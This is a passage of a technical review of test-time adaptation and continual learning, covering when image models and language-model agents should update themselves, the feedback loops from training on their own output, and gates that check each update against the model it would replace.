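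When a model resets after every image, each adaptation can be judged by its effect on that image alone. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* to sort adaptations one by one. Their main model was CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". One method they studied, test-time prompt tuning, makes 64 altered versions of the image and keeps the 10% with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts the text to make the average prediction over those versions more confident, and classifies the original image.

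An adaptation helps if it corrects a wrong prediction, harms if it causes a negative flip (a right prediction becoming wrong), and otherwise has no effect on accuracy. More than 90 percent of adaptations were useless or harmful on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on the satellite images of EuroSAT. Across 15 datasets, typically around 5 percent or fewer helped. Adaptation still raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7 to 68.9 percent, which means it corrected about 2 more errors per 100 images than it introduced.

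Jiang and colleagues then built a trigger to skip the useless adaptations. Before the model adapts, the trigger compares its prediction for the original image with its predictions for the altered versions on which it is confident. If the predictions are very similar, adaptation would change little, so the system keeps the original prediction. On ImageNet, skipping 85 percent of adaptations cut the running time of prompt tuning from 7.8 to 2.6 hours, while accuracy rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.0 percent. With a faster adaptation method, the trigger saved only about 8 percent of the running time.

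Given one image that adaptation corrects and one that it doesn't, the trigger ranked the corrected image higher 91 percent of the time on ImageNet, compared with 64 percent for a trigger based on confidence. But adaptation doesn't change whether the model is right on most of the uncorrected images, so this figure is a poor measure of how well the trigger avoids negative flips, where adaptation makes a correct prediction wrong. On photographs of pets, the trigger ranked the corrected image higher 96 percent of the time, but the model's accuracy with the trigger, averaged over different skip rates, was 87.3 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for skipping at random. Adaptation probably did more harm than good on that dataset, and the trigger kept the adaptations that changed predictions, whether for better or worse.

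Jiang and colleagues also report that different adaptation methods agree on whether adaptation helps for more than 90 percent of images, and they infer that whether it helps depends mostly on the image. But if only 5 percent of images benefit, two methods that helped unrelated sets of images would also agree about 90 percent of the time.

### When unlabelled evidence cannot settle the choice

A better selector might separate corrections from negative flips, but only if its inputs contain the necessary information. In *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) work out when the inputs contain that information.

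They assume a fixed, finite menu of actions, one of which is to leave the model frozen. A "world" consists of the joint distribution of images and right answers, together with the way images arrive, including batch size and order. Before acting, the selector receives some summary of the unlabelled images, such as the model's average confidence. The best action is the one with the lowest expected error on a new image. Let Θ(*Q*) be all the worlds under consideration in which the summary has the probability distribution *Q*, and let *A*\*(θ) be the set of best actions in world θ. The best action is identifiable from *Q* if

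$$\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta(Q)} A^*(\theta) \neq \varnothing$$

If all the worlds that produce the same evidence share at least one best action, the selector can choose it without knowing which world it is in. Otherwise, every choice is wrong in at least one of those worlds.

Suppose two equally likely worlds have the same distribution of evidence but different best actions. For any evidence *z*, let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*z*) and *p*<sub>1</sub>(*z*) be the probabilities that the selector picks the best action for the first and second world, respectively. These add up to at most 1 because the selector can pick only one action. Since the evidence has the same distribution in both worlds, the averages of *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> also add up to at most 1. The selector's chance of choosing correctly, averaged over the two worlds, is therefore at most one half. If every wrong choice adds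 at least Δ to the error rate, the expected extra error is at least Δ/2.

In Jhawar and Wang's numerical example, the two worlds have the same distribution of images and differ only in the right answers. In one world, the frozen model is wrong 56 percent of the time and the adapted model 25 percent. In the other, the figures are 21 and 53 percent. Any selector without labels has an average extra error of at least 15.6 percentage points, however many images it processes.

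The argument still applies when the evidence from the two worlds doesn't match exactly. Total variation distance measures how different two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance *d*, the selector chooses wrongly with a probability of at least (1 − *d*)/2, which is 40 percent when *d* is 0.2. Jhawar and Wang say this argument is standard in statistics. It doesn't show how often such pairs of worlds occur, so Jhawar and Wang look for such pairs in a simple model of adaptation and in image benchmarks.

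### Worked calculation: recentring a boundary

In the simple model, each image is a single number. Two equally common classes have means −μ and μ, each with standard deviation σ, and the frozen model puts the boundary between them at zero. A shift adds δ to every image. Recentring, a simplified version of re-estimating statistics, moves the boundary to the average of a batch of *n* images.

The frozen model's error grows with the size of the shift. The error after recentring does not depend on the shift at all, because the new boundary moves with the data. But the batch average is itself off by a random amount with variance (μ² + σ²)/*n*, so recentring is worse than freezing when nothing has shifted. For very large shifts the frozen model's error approaches one half, while the recentred model's error stays below that. The two errors are therefore equal at exactly one size of shift. For a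 small displacement of the boundary, the added error is proportional to the square of the displacement, so the crossing lies near

$$\delta_c \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With μ = 2 and σ = 1, recentring helps once the shift exceeds about 0.5 for a batch of 20 images, or 0.16 for a batch of 200. This fits the results on CIFAR-10-C, where re-estimation reduced accuracy only under mild corruptions. Its accuracy also rose from 82.3 to 83.6 percent as the batch grew from 32 to 512 images.

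Recentring does not always help when the average moves a lot, because a change in the mix of classes also moves the average. The table shows the error for the same two classes with very large batches, when the average has moved to 0.8.

| Cause of the new average | Frozen | Recentred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All images moved by 0.8 | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| The class centred on 2 now makes up 70% of images | 2.3% | 8.1% |

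In the second case the best boundary moves slightly to the left, because an ambiguous image is now more likely to belong to the more common class, but recentring moves it to the right. A selector that receives only the average cannot distinguish the two cases. A histogram of the images would distinguish them, because it would show two equal humps in the first case and two unequal humps in the second.

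### The same images in a different order

Many summaries also leave out the order in which images arrive, and this order can determine whether adaptation works. If a batch contains only dogs, its average feature values are typical of dogs, so subtracting them removes much of what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

Jhawar and Wang tested whether the best action depends on the order in which images arrive. They compared pairs of deployments that contained exactly the same images, one in random order and the other in a correlated order, where neighbouring images were related. The available actions were to keep the model frozen, re-estimate its statistics, or apply Tent or one of two newer methods, DeYO and ROID. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the best action differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs, and 82 of these reversals were strong. On DomainNet-126, which has images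 in different styles, it differed in 33 of 36 pairs, with 27 strong reversals.

They then trained selectors on deployments with known outcomes and tested them on corruptions or domain changes left out of training. The table shows how many percentage points of error each policy added compared with always choosing the best action.

| Policy | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always frozen | 4.98 | 1.93 |
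| Selector without order evidence | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Selector with order evidence | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The order evidence records how the frozen model's outputs change from one window of images to the next. On DomainNet-126, 11 numbers were enough, including how much the model's confidence and the mix of predicted classes varied between windows. The selector may have learned little more than to freeze the model in correlated deployments and use ROID in the others. The frozen model was best in all 36 correlated deployments, and ROID was best in 48 of the other 54, so this rule would have been right in 84 of 90 deployments, or 93.3 percent, which is exactly the selector's score.

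Order evidence did not help when the researchers built the CIFAR-100-C deployments at random instead of in matched pairs. The selector that used it added 0.34 points of error, while MORPHEUS, an existing selector that ignores order, added 0.21. Extra evidence improves the choice only if it separates deployments that need different actions.

### Inspecting the change

A system can get further evidence by computing the adaptation first and examining the result, which makes the selector a gate rather than a trigger. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ. The method takes one adaptation step for each scan, then measures how much of the image is marked differently and how many separate patches the changes form. Moving one edge of a heart chamber produces a single patch, while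 forty scattered specks suggest that the model is revising its answer incoherently. The researchers call this prediction fragmentation.

They define harm as the share of the changed area that lies in patches where the new marking has more errors than the old one. Across prostate scans, heart scans and street scenes, the number of patches had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.60 with harm, though this relation did not hold when the learning steps were much larger. Entropy had a correlation with harm of 0.12 on the prostate scans and 0.03 on the heart scans.

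The gate sorts scans into three groups by their fragmentation score, undoes the adaptation in the most fragmented group, and keeps a limited adaptation in the other two. On 230 heart scans, adapting for four steps on every scan left the average overlap with the correct marking unchanged but made the results worse on 58.7 percent of scans. With the gate, results got worse on 20.0 percent. Harmful changes made up 1.3 percent of the changed area with the gate, compared with 12.9 percent with the best fixed number of steps.

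However, the share of scans that improved also fell, from 41.3 to 23.5 percent, and the average overlap was 0.849 both with the gate and with the frozen model. The gate prevented most of the damage from adapting, but never adapting would have worked equally well. On 93 prostate scans, taking one adaptation step for every scan raised the average overlap from 0.738 to 0.752, but with the gate it was only 0.739. None of the signals that Wang and colleagues tested could predict whether a scan's overlap would fall.

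They also disclose that they could see the heart results while designing the gate. When they applied the design to a new set of prostate scans, changing only the cut-off scores, the harmful share fell from 22.8 to 13.9 percent. Undoing the same number of adaptations at random worked about as well on the prostate scans, although the gate had done better than random on the heart scans.

The two-world argument still applies when a gate inspects the change. If the images have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the adapted model's predictions, and a gate without labels cannot distinguish the two worlds. Fragmentation can help only when harmful changes happen to be more scattered than useful ones.

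### A few labels in the right places

Labels can distinguish between situations that differ only in the correct answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, introduce PORTAL, a gate that requests a few labels in each batch. It first computes the predictions of every candidate, such as the unchanged model and the same model with re-estimated statistics. If two candidates agree on an image, its label cannot show which of them is better, so PORTAL requests labels for images on which they disagree. It stops when the labels it is still allowed to request could not change which candidate wins, or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label.

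The candidate that failed worst combined re-estimated statistics with predictions from mirrored images. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it worked well when the classes were mixed. When the images arrived one class at a time, its accuracy was 22.6 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for the unchanged model. PORTAL reached 51.3 percent on the same stream, so nearly all its benefit came from not using the harmful candidate.

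In further tests, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler gate that adopted a candidate for a batch only if the candidate made fewer errors than the current model on the labelled images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never adopting the candidate.

| Dataset | Always adopt | Adopt after the label test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VLCS (photographs) | −11.3 | −0.4 |
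| PACS | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | +1.4 | +0.6 |

On PACS, three well-chosen labels per batch turned a candidate that was harmful on average into a useful one, with a gain of 2.3 points. Excluding the labeled images, the gain was 1.8 points, or 0.9 if the images to label were chosen at random. On ImageNet-C, where always adopting the candidate worked well, using the gate achieved less than half the gain of always adopting.

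Detecting a small difference between prediction rules takes many labels. In one comparison of two good rules, 75 random labels left a 24 to 39 percent chance of choosing the worse one. Old labels can also mislead. In a simulated stream where the right answers suddenly reversed, a selector that gave all past evidence full weight requested no new labels, and its accuracy fell from 72.2 to 22.5 percent. Gradually discounting old evidence raised accuracy to 67.7 percent.

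The labels were more useful as training data. When PORTAL also used them to train a new classifier for later batches, accuracy on PACS rose from 59.7 to 72.6 percent. Always using the new classifier would have given 73.0 percent, so selection slightly reduced the gain in this case.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the delayed effect of an update directly. They made two copies of a model, kept an update in one and undid it in the other, then gave both the same images. Keeping the update raised accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch and lowered it by 0.20 points on the next. The two effects nearly cancel, but a gate based only on the current batch would have accepted the update.

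### The time that adaptation takes

In all these comparisons, the next images arrive only after adaptation has finished. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) instead evaluates adaptation under three kinds of time pressure. In the first, images arrive at a fixed rate, so a slow system misses some of them. In the second, a user is waiting, and an answer loses value the longer it takes. In the third, the system has a limited total time for adaptation, after which it must run frozen.

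For images that arrive at a fixed rate, the score is

$$U = \alpha \times \text{accuracy on the batches served}$$

where α is the share of batches that the system manages to process. They tested nine methods on 15 kinds of corruption under 16 time constraints, 240 combinations in all. The method that was most often the best without time limits lost in 211 of them, and its score was on average 15 percent below the winner's.

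Suppose a batch of images arrives every 50 milliseconds. A frozen model can process every batch, while a model that needs 100 milliseconds to adapt and answer can process only half of them. If the frozen model is right 30 percent of the time on badly damaged images, the adapting model must be right more than 60 percent of the time on the batches it processes to give more correct answers overall. If the frozen model is right 60 percent of the time, the adapting model would give fewer correct answers even if it never made a mistake.

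## Experiments on language-model agents that learn from their own work

A language-model agent uses a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, to write commands that carry out tasks such as searching an online shop or sorting a mailbox. Some agents update their parameters by training on a record of their commands and the results. The updated model then chooses the next commands, so each update also shapes the data for the next one. By contrast, an image model that adapts to fog has no effect on the next photograph it receives.

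Suppose an agent in a household simulation types "look" slightly too often. Training on its own record makes "look" more likely, so the next record contains more of it and the next update raises its probability again. A fixed update rule does not stop this loop. A surprise trigger would eventually stop the updates, because surprise falls as the habit becomes more probable, but by then the model will already have learned the habit.

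### A model that trains on its own text

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, first studied this loop in models that only write text. The models take one learning step after every chunk of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) to store information in their parameters before it leaves the limited stretch of text they can read directly.

Each run began with eight chunks of a real book, and the model then wrote about 100 chunks of its own. One policy kept every update. The comparison policy also read its own text but discarded every update computed from it. At intervals, the researchers tested how well both policies predicted human-written passages from later in the book. They restored the model's previous state after each test so that the tests did not affect the run.

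The measure is average surprise per token, in nats (natural-logarithm units). For the smallest model, labelled 125M, surprise ended at 3.38 without the updates and 6.39 with them, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 600. The updates raised final surprise by 6.00 nats for the 760M model and 0.40 for the 3B model. The two policies performed almost equally well for the first 16,000 tokens, so a short trial would not have revealed the failure.

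The learning step itself worked. When Luo and colleagues ran the 125M model on real books throughout, keeping the updates lowered surprise by 0.034 nats. They found the same contrast in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which they updated with a standard training method. Updates from its own text raised surprise by 1.23 nats, while updates from real text lowered it by 0.17.

### Separating the causes

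To test whether generated text is bad training material regardless of which model writes it, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model write all the text while a second copy learned from it. The learner still trained on generated text after every chunk, but its updates could no longer change what it would read next. This removed 98.3 percent of the damage in the 125M model and 98.8 percent in the 760M model, so generated text alone did not explain most of it. The learner's parameters moved further from their starting values than in the closed loop, so the size of the total change did not explain the damage either.

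By the end of the closed loop, the text was almost entirely repetitive. To test whether reading such text does harm even without learning, the researchers gave recorded samples of it to models that had not written it. Reading it raised the 125M model's surprise on real passages by 1.61 nats. Reading it and keeping the updates raised surprise by 3.87 nats, so the updates added 2.27 nats. In the 3B model, the updates added 0.19 nats.

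In the last experiment, Luo and colleagues measured the effect of single updates. They copied the model just before it processed a chunk, kept the update in one copy and discarded it in the other, then compared the two copies' surprise on that chunk and on the next human-written passage. The difference measures the counterfactual utility of one update over a very short horizon, leaving out the compute it required. The table shows the change in surprise from keeping the update, so negative numbers are improvements.

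| What happened earlier in the run | Chunk it learned from | Next human passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates from generated text discarded | −0.137 | +0.0045 |
| All updates kept | −0.035 | +0.0381 |
| A frozen model wrote the text | −0.145 | +0.0018 |

In all three cases, the average update improved prediction of the text it came from and worsened prediction of everything else the researchers measured. A gate that tested updates only on that text would therefore accept most of them. In the closed loop, the harm per update grew over the run, from 0.006 nats at the first position to 0.113 nats at the last.

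Most of the late damage came from a few texts. In a related test that replayed eight chunks at a time, the average harm at the last position was 0.75 nats, but the median was 0.006. All the comparisons with harm above 0.5 nats came from four of the 24 generated texts. So most late updates did almost no harm, but the median update didn't help either, and an operator who rejected them all would have lost very little.

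Luo and colleagues could rank the harmful updates before applying them. An update tended to do more harm when training on the generated chunk and training on the next real passage would change the parameters in opposite directions. But calculating this requires the same passage they then used to measure the harm, so it explains the harm but can't be used as a trigger.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedies weaken learning in general. Resetting the parameters every eight chunks reduced the 125M model's gap from 3.01 to 0.17 nats, but kept only 44 percent of the benefit of learning on real text. Making every step one-sixteenth as large cut the harm by about two-thirds and the benefit by more than half.

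Real text reduces the harm from the loop of training on its own output if it arrives often enough. In a separate set of books, the loop added 1.19 nats of surprise. When the researchers replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced real ones, the added surprise fell to 0.07 nats. When they grouped the same 33 real chunks into bursts, it was 0.72 nats, because the model then trained on up to 12 of its own chunks in a row. An agent that receives all its user corrections once a day may therefore degrade more than one that receives the same number spread over the day.

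Luo and colleagues also built a gate called Settlement. It holds each candidate update until a human-written passage is available, then keeps the update if the model's surprise on that passage is no higher with the update than without it. On generated text, the gate accepted 22 of 936 updates in the 125M model and 18 of 312 in the 760M model. Final surprise was 0.07 nats above the no-update policy in the smaller model and 0.02 nats below it in the larger one. Neither difference was statistically clear, so the gate did about as well as never learning from generated text.

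On a stream of real text, the same gate accepted 89 of 113 updates. It improved prediction by 0.053 nats over no updating, compared with 0.045 for keeping every update. A much simpler rule keeps updates from human text and rejects those from the model's own text. On a mixed stream, this rule did slightly better than the gate when the source labels were correct, but the gate was clearly better once about 39 percent of the labels were wrong.

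One version of the gate tested 113 updates separately against the same starting model, approved all of them, and applied them together. The result was 1.09 nats worse than not updating. The single-parameter forecaster shows how this can happen. If its estimate is 1 too low, any one of ten increases of 0.3 would bring it closer to the truth, but all ten together would leave it 2 too high. Settlement avoids this by testing each candidate update on top of those it has already accepted.

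### Household tasks

Luo and colleagues tested an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to complete household tasks. The agent, based on the model Qwen3.8-27B, attempted 274 tasks in a row. After each task, the researchers scored the attempt, and then the agent learned from its own actions.

The experiments compared three policies. The first left the model's parameters unchanged, and the second kept every update. The third collected updates in a temporary copy of the model. About every 25 tasks, the current model and the copy attempted the same 20 validation tasks, and the system kept the whole block of updates only if the copy completed more tasks. Each policy ran with three random seeds, and the two learning policies ran at two update sizes. The table shows average completion rates in percent.

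| Policy | Update size | All 274 tasks | Last 134 tasks | Blocks kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No updates | – | 82.1 | 86.8 | – |
| Every update kept | 8 | 43.9 | 27.6 | all |
| Every update kept | 16 | 30.7 | 18.7 | all |
| Blocks checked | 8 | 83.8 | 91.0 | 12 of 36 |
| Blocks checked | 16 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 7 of 36 |

Results varied widely between runs when the agent kept every update. At both update sizes, two of the three runs completed none of the last 134 tasks. Given the averages across runs, the third must have completed about 83 percent of them at the smaller size and 56 percent at the larger. An operator who tried the policy only once, at the smaller size, could have concluded that it was nearly harmless.

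Checking prevented these collapses, but Luo and colleagues caution that it showed no reliable overall gain over leaving the model alone. The difference of 1.1 to 1.7 points is three to five extra tasks per run, and results varied between runs by more than that. Checking also took 480 validation attempts per run (12 decisions, each testing both models on 20 tasks), so the counterfactual utility is negative unless an extra completed task is worth roughly 100 attempts or more. The higher rates on the last 134 tasks might mean that the benefits of accepted updates appear later. A longer run with more seeds could test that.

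The choice of measure mattered more in WebShop, where an agent looks for products that match a request. Keeping every update gave the highest average reward, which includes partial credit, but the fewest exact matches. The average reward was 0.33 without updates, 0.38 with checked updates and 0.44 with every update kept, while the agent met 16.0, 18.5 and 10.5 percent of requests exactly, respectively. The gate kept 10 of 180 blocks over five seeds. Checked updates produced only slightly more exact matches than no updates, and the validation requests may overlap with the final test.

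All these results concern changes to parameters. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the updates changed small add-on matrices and left the main parameters fixed.

### Learning from a better agent

Updating helped much more when the records came from a stronger model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight learning methods, mostly on the language model Qwen3-8B. Only some of these methods change the model's parameters.

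| Method | What changes | What it learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA | The text of the prompt | Reflection on its attempts |
| ACE | A written playbook | Reflection on its attempts |
| SFT | Parameters | Correct answers or successful records |
| SDFT | Parameters | The model's own earlier version as a teacher |
| GRPO | Parameters | Rewards for its attempts |
| SDPO | Parameters | Comparisons between its better and worse attempts |
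| Cartridges | An added memory, with the model frozen | Questions and answers about the new material |
| In-place TTT | Some parameters, with a temporary change for each input | The input text |

The researchers tested these methods in four scenarios: unrelated subjects in sequence, facts that change, a gradually changing financial market, and chains of web tasks in which each step depends on the one before. In one chain, the agent creates a label in a mailbox, renames it, then applies the renamed label to a particular email. A program inspects the mailbox after each step, so an agent that merely claims success gets no credit.

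The web tasks tested only two methods. Without training, Qwen3-8B completed none of the chains of three or more steps. SFT raised its success rate to 40.0 percent on three-step chains, 20.0 percent on five-step chains and 6.7 percent on ten-step chains. SFT changed the model's parameters, but the training data contained only successful records from larger models. Qwen3-8B's own mistakes could not enter that data, so the kind of feedback loop that ruined the ALFWorld agents did not occur.

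ACE, which builds a playbook from the agent's own attempts and leaves the parameters unchanged, raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. The researchers didn't set aside chains for testing, so part of the gain may come from notes about the test tasks.

In the sequence of subjects, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved financial accuracy by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared when GEPA adapted the prompt to biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three subjects. Its teacher is a copy of the model from the previous stage, which pulls the learner back towards its earlier behaviour. Each subject required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero,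 so some of the apparent forgetting may be because the model forgot the format rather than the knowledge.

### Changed facts and stable facts

A useful update to a model's knowledge should replace outdated facts and leave the rest unchanged. To test this, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. For each of the three intervals, they trained the model on 500 facts that had changed, then tested it on 50 other changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same.

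At first there seemed to be a sharp trade-off between learning changed facts and retaining stable ones. With SDFT, the share of correct answers about stable facts fell from about 30 to 15 percent over the three rounds. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 24 percent in the last round, but its score on stable facts fell from 32 to 26 percent. GRPO improved on changed facts by 6.2 points in the second round without a matching loss on stable ones, but with 50 questions that is about three more correct answers.

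Much of the trade-off disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many of the recorded changes affected only formatting or the order of a list. The researchers removed these, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. In the cleaned test, SDFT no longer lowered scores on stable facts, but neither SDFT nor SFT learned the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last round, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, with little or no loss on stable facts.

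The cleaned result comes from one random seed, so the gain of 0.05 is weak evidence that these methods can update facts selectively. The difference between the two versions is more informative, because an operator who used the original data would have blamed the learning method for damage that came partly from treating every edit as news.

GRPO did worse in the financial scenario, where the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. Such reports contain only a weak signal, so the reward often depended on luck, and GRPO's accuracy fell on both earlier and later years. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from around 50 percent to about 62 percent. But the later-year average covers fewer years as training proceeds, and each year has only 50 test reports. When one year remains, the standard error is about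 7 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

### How surprising text spreads

Tests on stable facts check whether an update erases knowledge, but an update can also make a model apply new knowledge where it does not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as a colour, a place or a job. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

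The researchers call this spread priming. To measure it, they took unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", divided the keyword's probability after learning by its probability before learning, and averaged the ratio over the openings. A score of 1 means no spread. Because the score measures relative change, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts as a hundredfold increase, even though users would still hardly ever see the word.

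The best predictor of the spread was the probability the model gave the keyword in a text before training on that text. The spread was clear when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and very small when it was above. This pattern held in three families of language models and appeared after as few as three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training batches apart. The spread was much weaker in openings on a different theme, such as jobs when the text was about a colour. When the model only read the text in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, the keyword's probability predicted the spread much less well.

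A probability of 1 in 1,000 is a surprise of 6.9 nats. A trigger that allows learning only from text above that level would select exactly the texts whose effects spread furthest, and a rule that takes larger steps when surprise is greater might spread those effects further. Similarly, the system that Choi tested writes more questions for more surprising passages. Surprising facts are still worth learning from, because a model gains little from facts it can already predict. But testing whether the model learned a fact cannot show how far the effects spread, so the operator also has to test the model on other subjects, such as sand and polluted water.

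Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the spread while the model still learned the original text. One lengthens the text with intermediate descriptions that make the keyword less surprising, for example by describing a warm, bright red before using the word "vermilion". For the texts that spread most, this reduced the median priming score by 75 percent in Google's PaLM 2 and by about 50 percent in two other models. The other method discards the largest 8 percent of the parameter changes, which reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 percent.

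The researchers do not know why priming occurs or why the second remedy works. A surprising text might cause more priming because learning it takes a larger change in probability. Priming rose with memorization in PaLM 2, but not in the other two models.

### Where to store new knowledge

Another way to limit side effects is to choose which parameters may change. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, compared two places for storing new knowledge in a large language model. One is LoRA, a pair of small trainable matrices added to each large one:

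$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows together contain only 128,000. But the product *BA* can change how the model processes any input.

The other place is an n-gram memory, a large table in which the model looks up rows based on the last two or three tokens. Training on a new task changes only the rows that the task's texts use. If a later text uses none of those rows, the model processes it exactly as before.

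Wu taught the model seven tasks in sequence, each on the word forms of a different language, from Northern Sami to Amharic. One version trained only the memory table. Another trained the same LoRA pair for each matrix across all seven tasks. A third trained a new pair for each task and merged it into *W* before the next. After each task, Wu gave the model unrelated mathematics problems and measured how much its internal representation of them had changed, meaning the set of numbers from which the last layer computes its prediction. The results table gives this change as a percentage of the original representation's size.

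| Tasks learned | N-gram memory | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.2 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 74.7 | 52.4 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 76.2 |
| 7 | 26.4 | 97.3 | 64.4 |

With the memory table, almost all the change in the representation came from the first task. Later tasks moved it largely back and forth. With shared LoRA, the change more than doubled over the seven tasks, though not steadily. On programming problems, the memory table's change stayed between 13 and 15 percent, while shared LoRA's rose from 25 to 39 percent and merged LoRA's from 25 to 35 percent.

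These figures do not measure lost ability. Shared LoRA moved the mathematics representations most, yet the model's predictions of the correct solutions improved by 0.10 nats per token from start to end. Its predictions of program code worsened by 0.08. With the memory table, both changes were close to zero.

The memory table also learned new tasks less well, which may explain part of its stability. It had between 8 and 24 million trainable parameters per task, compared with 2.8 billion for LoRA, so the experiment varied how many parameters were trained as well as where they were. The table did not protect the tasks from each other, because different languages shared some rows. From when the model learned a task to the end of the sequence, its surprise at the correct answers rose by an average of 0.31 nats with the table, 0.30 with shared LoRA and 0.16 with merged LoRA. All these results come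 from a single training run.

This evidence favors the table if an operator cares most about a model's general abilities, and merged LoRA if the model must retain every newly learned task. A gate that tested only general mathematics and code would miss the table's main weakness.

### Agents with frozen parameters

An agent can also learn without changing its model. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) froze the parameters of Gemini 3.6 Flash and let the agent change the text and code around the model. ReasoningBank saves lessons from past tasks and retrieves the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrites a section of the prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the stored notes and the program that controls the agent.

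Each method worked through streams of tasks in blocks of 50, and the agent did not know when a new kind of task began. At every block boundary, the researchers tested the agent on separate tasks from all the blocks in the stream, including blocks it had not reached yet. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the original agent and the agent at the end of the stream.

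| What changed between blocks | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic (different databases) | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow (same tools, different procedure) | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain (science, software tools, databases) | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Average, including a fourth, mixed stream | +2.5 | +3.7 | +1.4 |

Learning therefore helped on average, but not when only the topic changed. Freezing the parameters did not prevent forgetting. In the workflow stream, the agent first had to ask users for missing information, then received requests that already contained everything and lost credit for unnecessary questions. GEPA had raised accuracy on the first kind of request by 15.5 points by the end of its block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second block. Retrieval's gain on the first kind fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points, because the two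 kinds of request looked alike and the agent could retrieve advice for the wrong one.

Meta-Harness already has a gate that accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks from the current block. In the domain stream, its gain on science tasks still fell from 8.9 to 4.4 points while it learned other kinds of work. A validation set of only current tasks cannot detect this loss, whether the system changes its parameters or its prompt.

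## Testing candidate updates against the model they would replace

An operator can often estimate an update's counterfactual utility by saving the system's full state just before a learning step and making two copies. One copy takes the step, the other skips it, and both then process the same cases. Luo and colleagues tested single updates this way.

### Two branches from one state

The copies must include everything that affects later behaviour, not only the parameters. Most neural networks learn with an optimizer that carries part of each movement over into the next. With a momentum factor of 0.9, a learning step of size 1 causes further movements of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, which add up to 9. If the operator undoes the step in the parameters but not in the optimizer's memory, and both branches keep learning, the branch without the update will still undergo nine-tenths of the total movement.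 The comparison will then show only about a tenth of the update's effect.

Running both branches on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each branch is right 90 percent of the time, and the update corrects 1.5 percent of cases and breaks another 1.5 percent. The branches differ on 3 percent of cases, so the variance of the difference is 0.03 per case. With a separate sample for each branch, the variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the operator needs six times as many cases in each sample for the same precision.

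In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used branches to study forgetting. They trained language models to label the sentiment of texts with codes, then tested whether the models could still answer questions they had previously answered correctly. A constraint removed the part of each learning step that, judging by the local slope, would raise the loss on a sample of old questions. In the first study, all 8,192 constrained updates satisfied the constraint, but the Mistral model kept only about 4 percent of its old correct answers.

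An example from the paper shows how acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in loss. The old loss is half the squared distance from a centre, and the system starts at distance 1. To a first approximation, a step at right angles to the line from the centre doesn't change the loss. But if the system takes ten such steps of 0.1, all in the same direction because it hasn't recalculated the slope, the loss doubles from 0.5 to 1.

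In a follow-up experiment, Ma and colleagues compared four versions of the constraint. At five points in each of eight runs, they started all four from the same parameters, optimizer state and training batch. Protecting each category of old question separately, instead of all of them together, reduced the rise in surprise after one step by 0.0055 nats (95 percent interval 0.0011 to 0.0099). Over full runs of 128 updates, the model kept 77 percent of old answers on two strict question sets with the separate constraint and 55 percent with the joint one, but on an earlier set it kept about 97 percent with either. These figures are for constraints applied before the optimizer processed the step. When Ma and colleagues applied the joint constraint afterwards, the model kept only 7 percent of old answers on the earlier set.

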